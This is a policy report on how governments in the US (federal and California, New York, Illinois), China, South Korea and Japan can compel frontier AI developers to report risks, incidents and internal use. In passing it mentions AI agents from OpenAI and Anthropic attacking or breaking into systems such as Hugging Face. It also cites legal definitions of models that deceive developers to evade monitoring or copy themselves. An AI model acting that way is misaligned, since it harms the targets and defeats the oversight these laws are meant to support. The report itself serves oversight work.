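Most of the Act's powers expired on 30 September 2025 (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse*). Congress revived them that November until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence authorisation act then extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

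The latest extension of the Defense Production Act lasts until 11 December 2026. It appears in section 2004 of an August bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The bill the House took up on 1 September has a division with the same title (Congressional Record, 2026), and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed that bill the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the Act to support oil production on 22 October, so his administration evidently regarded it as still in force.

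Section 2004 changes only the expiry date, so the wording that lawyers disputed in 2023 remains. A president could therefore revive the survey without asking Congress while the Act is in force. Section 705 isn't among the few provisions of the Act that never expire, so the power to demand information will lapse unless Congress extends the Act in time.

A longer renewal is in doubt. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the powers to September 2031, and a House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's new provisions on collecting information include reports on federal agencies' strategies for using the Act, which would not settle the argument about AI developers.

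### Other ways to get information

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can send companies written questions without suspecting them of breaking the law, as it did to social media companies in 2020. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

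The FTC may learn a lot this way if it uses its compulsory powers. But its job is to protect consumers and competition, so it is better placed to act on what a company sells or promises than on what it does privately. The FTC could pursue a developer for deception if it advertised safety tests it hadn't run, but would find it harder to pursue one that had made no promises about an unreleased model. Bullock and colleagues think the FTC's powers may help the government track AI development but are unlikely to support a licensing system.

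Export controls give the government information when a company applies for a licence. The Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 items that companies cannot send abroad, or to certain countries, without one. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. If the weights of a frontier model were on the list, a developer might need a licence before some of its foreign engineers could work with them.

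The Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Even with such a rule, officials would learn about a proposed transfer from an export license application, but little about how the model behaves. Export controls also generally do not apply to published software, so they would not cover open-weight models.

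Section 4.2 of Biden's order also invoked emergency economic powers, telling Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. From these reports, officials would learn about some training they could not otherwise see, but nothing about American developers. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject an attempt to use the same powers to make American companies submit models for review.

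The government can also write conditions into its contracts. An agency that buys a model could require test results, incident reports and a right to inspect the developer's security, and it could cancel the contract if the developer refused. Bullock and colleagues thought it reasonably likely that the government would use such conditions to oversee AI. The conditions could be very effective with a company that wants federal business. But a developer can decline the contract, and an agency would struggle to justify questions about models it isn't buying.

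Finally, congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could legislate. They don't need a law about AI or evidence of an offence. They could therefore use a subpoena to learn about internal objections to a release, which few other federal powers would allow. But the majority party controls the committees, so the use of subpoenas depends on its priorities. If a company refuses to comply, enforcement may take months or years of contempt proceedings and litigation. Committees also have few staff who could interpret a training log, so subpoenas are better suited to investigating a known incident than to regular monitoring.

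### What the government has in December 2026

In place of Biden's order, the administration relies on the voluntary testing agreements and on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

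An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. The president withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

Even if every developer took part, the June order would leave large gaps. A model whose main danger was biological might never qualify, because the test covers only hacking. And since the 30 days are tied to a planned release, a model that a company kept for its own use might never reach the government.

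The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to gain visibility without a formal approval process. The clause doesn't mention reporting duties, so it would not stop the president from requiring reports under another law.

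On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

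External auditors could still improve what companies know about themselves, and perhaps what they tell the government. But the accord gives no American agency a legal right to set the scope of an audit, approve the auditor or receive the result. Britain's FCA can do all three with a skilled-person report. If a company told customers that it followed the accord and then ignored it, however, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive.

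### The arguments over compulsory rules

The administration's main argument is that American companies lead in AI partly because they are lightly regulated. In the June order, Trump attributes the lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, a rule that delayed American models would help Chinese developers, while voluntary cooperation would give the government early access with less burden on developers.

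Ball and Frazier also propose that developers give CAISI two or three weeks to test models before release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it could alert the government's cybersecurity agency, which could use an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Developers would have a reason to take part, because a company that skipped the tests and then contributed to a wave of cyberattacks would face a public backlash. The plan would need no new law, and it usefully specifies what officials would do with the information.

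Critics of the voluntary approach can point out, as Ball and Frazier do, that developers may know what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against it. Ball and Frazier also acknowledge that the biggest uncertainty in their plan is whether developers would agree to it. Fear of bad publicity is a reasonable incentive to cooperate before a major release, but it is much weaker when a company uses a model internally and nobody outside knows it exists. A legal duty would also apply to the developers least willing to cooperate.

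The argument about burdens is stronger against licensing than against reporting, because a licence can delay a release. The reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have let companies train and release models without waiting for approval. Its estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork would hardly have changed the race with China. Stolen reports could have changed it, since they would have described unreleased models and their defences, so the government would have needed to protect the reports well.

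### Federal bills and state laws

Bullock and colleagues conclude that comprehensive oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than Biden's order. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, provide materials that could include code, training data and model weights. Those that did not comply could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's main provisions would add to state laws without replacing them. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

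In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, December 2025), President Trump called for a federal law that would set a light national standard for AI and override (pre-empt) conflicting state laws. He argued that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might even force models to produce false results.

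Developers would find it easier to comply with one set of reporting requirements than with several. But if Congress overrode state reporting duties without creating a federal one, the government would get less information than before.

The same order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. This is the closest the administration has come to proposing compulsory reports. However, the commission might lack the legal authority to impose one. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory model review, and a reporting standard could face a similar objection.

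Congress could also attach AI provisions to the defence authorisation act for 2027. According to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the House passed its version in July 2026, but the Senate had not debated its own by late October, and AI was among the subjects still to be negotiated. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the reporting duties in state laws remain in force unless Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation displaces them.

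## What must developers report under US state laws?

California was the first state to make frontier developers report to it on the dangers of their models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under each law, developers must publish some information and send other information to the state in confidence.

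The three laws cover almost the same companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. California's count includes the computing power that a developer later uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a very capable model and report much less about it than Google would.

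### What reaches the state of California

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act doesn't give officials a right to see that text.

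A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, because the Act counts a model as deployed only once third parties can use it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

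This is probably the most valuable part of the law for a safety institute, since outsiders can learn hardly anything about internal use otherwise. But the developer writes the summary, and the Act doesn't specify what it must contain. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer that had handed most of its research over to AI could leave that out of the summary if its assessment didn't connect it with such a catastrophe.

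The summaries can also arrive late. On a quarterly schedule, Anthropic could have announced Mythos Preview before California received any summary covering the weeks when Anthropic's staff were already using it.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The Act's definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
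- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The entry on deception is the only one that covers near misses. A model that broke out of its restrictions without deceiving anyone might not qualify. The developer is also the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the entry on weights until someone died or was injured. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report the theft itself.

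If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report, whereas signatories of the EU code must send updates and a final report.

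The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, so CAISI could see them if California chose to share them. The Act doesn't give the office this permission for the summaries about internal use, which it must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

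### Reports from employees

SB 53 also protects some employees who report their company to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A developer can't forbid or punish such a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

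These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee every month and tell its officers and directors about the concerns every quarter. This should leave a record of the concerns, but the Act doesn't require the company to send it to the state. Officials would probably see it only if an employee also went to them or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit.

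### The first year of SB 53

There appears to be no published count of the reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The official listing for that summary, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, the office received in 2026.

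The first summary may leave much unclear. If it shows very few incidents, developers may have had few, the definition may have excluded most incidents, or companies may have failed to report them. The summary also doesn't have to include how many assessments of internal use were received or how good they were. The attorney general must produce a separate annual report on disclosures by employees, also from January 2027.

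### New York's new office

Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act much more like SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents as California does, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. That period can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't easily delay the report by prolonging its investigation. Large developers must also send quarterly summaries about internal use, unless the state agrees to a different schedule.

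The reports go to New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state budget provides $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and large developers will share the cost of running the scheme.

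Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, under the section set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement names the company's main owners and three contacts for officials. This is a registration duty rather than a licence, because the section doesn't allow DIGIT to assess a model first or refuse a properly completed statement. The state opened its registration portal in November. A spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

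DIGIT can also ask for more than the Act requires, which California's office cannot do under SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it make rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples include further information after a critical incident. DIGIT could therefore try to make follow-up reports compulsory, or to require regular figures on internal use, without new legislation. A developer might object that DIGIT may only "consider" such requirements, not impose them, but that reading would leave the provision with almost no effect.

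A rule normally applies to every company in a category and takes months to make, so it wouldn't help an official who wanted to question one developer the morning after a strange incident. The disclosure statement is more flexible, since it must contain "all the information required by the office", but companies renew it only every two years or after certain changes. The Act makes a company's contacts responsible for receiving official inquiries, but it doesn't expressly oblige the company to answer. DIGIT and the attorney general may have subpoena powers under older laws, though the legislature didn't write those laws with AI research in mind.

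The RAISE Act doesn't give the state a right to test models either. Hochul has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Unless the state finds another legal basis, the centre will need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, as Britain's AISI does.

New York's rules on sharing are broader than California's. DIGIT can share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign safety institute. The Act exempts both from public-records requests, but the exemption for the summaries cites section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and someone requesting the summaries could try to argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

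### Independent audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) adds an outside check on what developers say. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of their assessments of internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

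From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. An auditor may be able to find out whether a company ran the tests it described, which an official cannot do by reading a summary. But the audit partly measures a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The developer also hires the auditor, whereas Britain's FCA has the final say over who writes a skilled-person report.

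According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 sets rules for audit access and for how companies report, keep and publish the results. The public should therefore see at least some of the findings. It is less clear how much of an unpublished report state officials will see. They would need the full version to learn about security weaknesses, which companies have good reason not to publish.

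California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. Neither appears to give officials a new right to question a developer. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary.

The two laws could still make audits more trustworthy. California must certify the first verification organisations by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so Illinois developers may be able to choose from auditors that California has vetted. Standards for independence matter because even a respected evaluator may need a developer's help. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's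 *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

### How the laws compare

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | The same | Closely follows the other two |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident; assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Closely follows the other two |
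| Deadline | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Summaries: every three months or on the developer's schedule | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Summaries: every three months or on an agreed schedule | Incidents: 72 hours. Summaries: at regular intervals |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident reports |
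| Follow-up power | None in the Act | Further reporting duties, by rule | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These penalties are small for large frontier developers, which all have annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. An attorney general could seek penalties for several violations at once, and a developer might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine. In California and New York, the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a penalty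 under either Act.

### The complaint about divergent rules

Lawyers who advise AI companies object that each state is adding its own rules. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the RAISE Act "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline. The Trump administration wants to avoid "50 discordant" state standards, according to its executive order (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*).

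State officials reply that they are building a common standard while the federal government does nothing. Governor Kathy Hochul said that New York had built on California's law to create a "unified benchmark", according to her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. McNerney said that California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks because the federal government was "unable or unwilling to do so".

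So far, the texts mostly support the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that can report to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California well within its 15-day deadline. If a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own ever exists, both states can accept compliance with it, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

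The complaint will become stronger if DIGIT adds many requirements or if other states define incidents differently. Separate reporting is also a problem for governments, because several state offices will hold information about the same few developers, and neither California nor New York has to share what it receives with the other or with CAISI.

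## What have China, South Korea and Japan put into law?

China, South Korea and Japan all have rules under which officials can question AI companies. China's regulators have the broadest powers, but use them mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and enter offices, but the fines for not complying are small. Japan's government can investigate but cannot punish a company that ignores it, and in November 2026 it published plans to change that.

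| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 |
| When officials can ask | When they inspect a service | When they suspect a breach or receive a complaint | When they study AI trends or cases of harm to people's rights |
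| Heaviest penalty in these rules | Suspension of the service | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
| Who receives the answers | The internet regulator and other ministries | Ministry of Science and ICT | The national government, in practice the Cabinet Office |

### China's filings and inspections

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued generative AI rules with six other central government bodies in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). Article 17 of the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The article sets no deadline, but in practice regulators expect a company to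 finish the process before it opens a chatbot to the public.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical standard for these assessments in February 2024. A company had to test its model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also needed a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those it was asked. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

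Officials can demand more information when they inspect a service. Under Article 19, the provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, the rules used to label it, and how the algorithms work. It must also provide any technical help and data the inspectors need. Officials don't have to suspect a breach first. Institutions and individuals who take part in an assessment or inspection must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential.

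The measures leave most penalties to China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a breach, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses. The risk of suspension gives a company that depends on Chinese customers a strong reason to answer regulators.

### Controlling content and monitoring capabilities

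Article 4 of the measures bans output such as violent or obscene material and harmful false information, and requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. An assessment based on these rules mostly shows whether a model gives acceptable answers, not what it could do without its safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses every forbidden political question may still be very good at finding flaws in software.

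The two aims overlap a little, since instructions for making a bomb are both illegal content and evidence of a dangerous ability. The 2024 standard also advised companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. But its pass marks were based on content, so a company could meet them without measuring any of these abilities.

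Inspectors could use Article 19 to investigate dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to tell whether they do. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has registered, but not what their providers told it. The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, the CAC might therefore learn nothing about a model that a developer kept for its own researchers.

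Recent changes have not closed this gap. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks but no detailed duty to report on frontier models. In November 2026 the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, published draft guidance for comment. According to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), companies would have to prevent output that endangers national security or goes against mainstream values, and set up emergency procedures and a channel for complaints. A company that had taken reasonable measures could face less liability, which would give companies a reason to document their safeguards, but the draft is again mainly about output.

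China's closest counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research organisations launched in 2025. The 2023 measures give it no right to the information that companies file. Regulators could ask its members to help with an assessment, and the duty of secrecy would then apply to those members.

### South Korea's threshold and investigations

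South Korea's AI Basic Act has two separate sets of stricter duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. One covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where mistakes could seriously affect people's lives or rights, such as in assessing school pupils. The other, in Article 32, covers "high-performance" AI whatever its use, and comes much closer to monitoring frontier models.

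South Korea's science ministry set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations in its notice for the decree that implements the Act, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). This is the total used in training, as in California's law. The Stimson Center describes it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed, not the size of a training run. Companies above the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect its users and report the results to the ministry. The Act also covers foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea.

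Article 40 of the Act, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, gives the ministry the power to investigate. If the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties, or someone reports one, it can require a company to submit material, or it can send officials to the company's premises to examine records. It can then order the company to stop or correct any breach it finds.

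An official who noticed an odd trend in several companies' safety reports could not use Article 40 just to find out what was causing it. This limit matters less because Article 32 imposes a broad duty to manage risks, and an alarming report could suggest that a company had failed in that duty. The Asia Business Daily reports that the draft decree also let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if a complaint seemed to be for personal gain or meant to obstruct officials.

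The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for most of California's duties, takes in that much in about 20 minutes. The ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. Refusing to hand over documents isn't on this list, so a company that refused might face no fine unless it then disobeyed an order.

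So far the ministry has mostly refrained from using even these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, which the law firm Shin & Kim says applies to investigations, corrective orders and fines. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that there would be no investigations during this period, but the US government's International Trade Administration describes exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

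A grace period is reasonable for small companies still working out whether a new law applies to them, and the ministry has opened a help desk for them. It makes less sense for the few developers that could reach the 10^26 threshold, which have lawyers and already report under other laws. A break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 would probably not have met the exception unless it had seriously harmed people. The ministry has begun an early review of the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, so its powers may change before it has used them much.

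The Act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis to assess safety, but companies report to the ministry. The Act's table of contents, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, lists an article on delegating authority, so the ministry might be able to give the safety institute some of the work. Unless it does, the safety institute has no right to see the reports and would have to rely on an informal arrangement.

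### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage the use of AI. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI and analyses cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights. It can then offer guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but the Act has no penalties. The government may publish relevant information, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*, so a company that refuses to cooperate mainly risks its reputation.

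Japan's government tried this approach in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of others without their consent. The Cabinet Office asked X, Musk's social media platform, to improve its safeguards and sent it written questions about them (The Straits Times, *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*). Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said on 16 January that X had not yet responded to the request for improvements (The News International, *Japan launches probe into 'Grok AI' following global scrutiny over 'inappropriate' content*, 2026).

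Neither article says whether the questions were formally sent under Article 16, although the case fits its wording. By the time Onoda spoke, xAI had restricted Grok's ability to edit images of real people. But several other governments were investigating and some had blocked the chatbot, so Japan can't be given much credit for the change. The change also didn't necessarily answer the Japanese government's questions, because a company can change a product without explaining how the problem arose.

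X may not have been the only difficulty. In November 2026 a government working group published an outline for revising the Act. The outline said that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the official papers. It did not name the companies or the investigations, so it is unclear how often this happened or how much the missing answers mattered.

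The working group had found other weaknesses at its first meeting in October. Some members pointed out that Article 16 is written for cases where somebody's rights have already been infringed, and questioned whether officials could use it to ask for reports when there was only a risk of harm. Others noted that Japan's laws for particular industries apply mostly to the use of AI and leave the development and testing of models without rules. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) takes these comments from the official minutes, which do not name the speakers.

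### The penalties Japan is planning

A government panel presented a fuller draft on 27 November. It would cover only advanced AI services that could cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan. Providers would have to prevent their models from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They would also have to tell the government when they detect serious harm or a specific risk of it, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

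The second part of that reporting duty could cover some near misses, which incident rules elsewhere often exclude. The panel has not chosen a deadline, but the draft mentions California's 15-day limit and the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois.

The government could also require reports, recommend that a company correct a problem and, if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason, order it to act. A company would face a penalty for disobeying the order or refusing to report. The working group called these "indirect" penalties because they would not apply directly to how a company develops or uses AI. A company that reported a dangerous fault would not be punished for the fault itself, so it would have less reason to hide it.

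The size of the penalty is undecided. The draft contains no figure, but the newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum of 100 million yen, about $627,000. That would be about 30 times South Korea's maximum but still small for OpenAI or Anthropic, which Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes as the draft's apparent targets. The panel also hasn't decided whether officials should be able to inspect premises. The draft proposes to consider whether they need this power and, if they do, to limit it and protect trade secrets.

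Companies disagreed about how far the reform should go. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported binding duties to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It wanted several countries to accept the same report. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release. It also wanted incident reports to focus on cases that had caused serious harm in Japan, which would exclude near misses. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked officials to request no more than they needed and to take care with trade secrets.

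Japan's government hopes to amend its AI law during parliament's ordinary session in 2027, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Japan's AI Safety Institute currently has no right of its own to the information that companies give the government. After the amendment, it could carry out technical investigations. The working group also wants to expand the institute's legal role, but has not decided whether the institute would receive companies' reports directly.

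### What the comparison shows

China's experience suggests that companies will explain a great deal about their models when they need a regulator's approval to reach customers. A government could copy the duty to explain without the controls on speech, because Article 19 would work just as well if inspectors asked about hacking or biological weapons. A government that didn't want to make companies pass an assessment before release would need a different penalty. It would also have to ask about internal use, which China's measures don't cover.

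South Korea has a threshold suited to frontier models and requires companies to report results, so its ministry should eventually receive information without having to ask. But enforcement is weak if a report is poor or doesn't arrive. A company that cares about its standing in South Korea will probably cooperate anyway, but a $20,000 fine adds almost no pressure on a company that doesn't care.

Japan's experience is the most direct evidence on whether concern for reputation is enough to make companies cooperate. Japan tried a duty to cooperate without penalties and concluded within about 15 months that it needed them. The evidence is thin because the government has published so little about the companies that refused. But the decision to add penalties is more persuasive because Japan wanted to avoid heavy regulation and still intends to leave most AI to existing laws and guidelines. The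 planned law would apply to services with users in Japan, so a frontier developer could still use a new model internally for months without telling the Japanese government.

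## How can trade secrets stay secret once a government holds them?

Commercial confidentiality is the legal protection of trade secrets and other business information whose disclosure would harm its owner. It mainly limits what officials can do with the information they obtain, and rarely lets a company refuse a regulator's demand for it. In some countries, officials can go to prison for disclosing it without permission. These limits also help the government, because a developer that expects its answers to leak will disclose as little as the law allows.

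### What developers fear to lose

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might be reluctant to report because competitors could exploit what they disclose, and news of incidents could damage their reputations or help people sue them. These harms would fall on the company, but some leaks would also endanger people who have no connection with it, and a government should worry about those most. The table ranks six kinds of information roughly by the total harm a leak could do. The ranking is for a very capable closed model, since an open-weight model has no secret weights to lose.

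| Information | Harm to the company | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high: a thief gets the model without paying to train it | Very high: a thief can remove the safeguards |
| Security weaknesses | Low in themselves, but they may lead to a theft | High until the developer fixes them |
| Unreleased capabilities | Moderate: rivals learn what is possible | Low for a test score, high for a record of how testers got a weapon recipe |
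| Training methods | High: rivals can copy them | Moderate: less careful developers can catch up |
| Data sources | Moderate: rivals can copy the choice, and copyright owners may sue | Usually low |
| Release plans | High for a few weeks, then almost nothing | Low |

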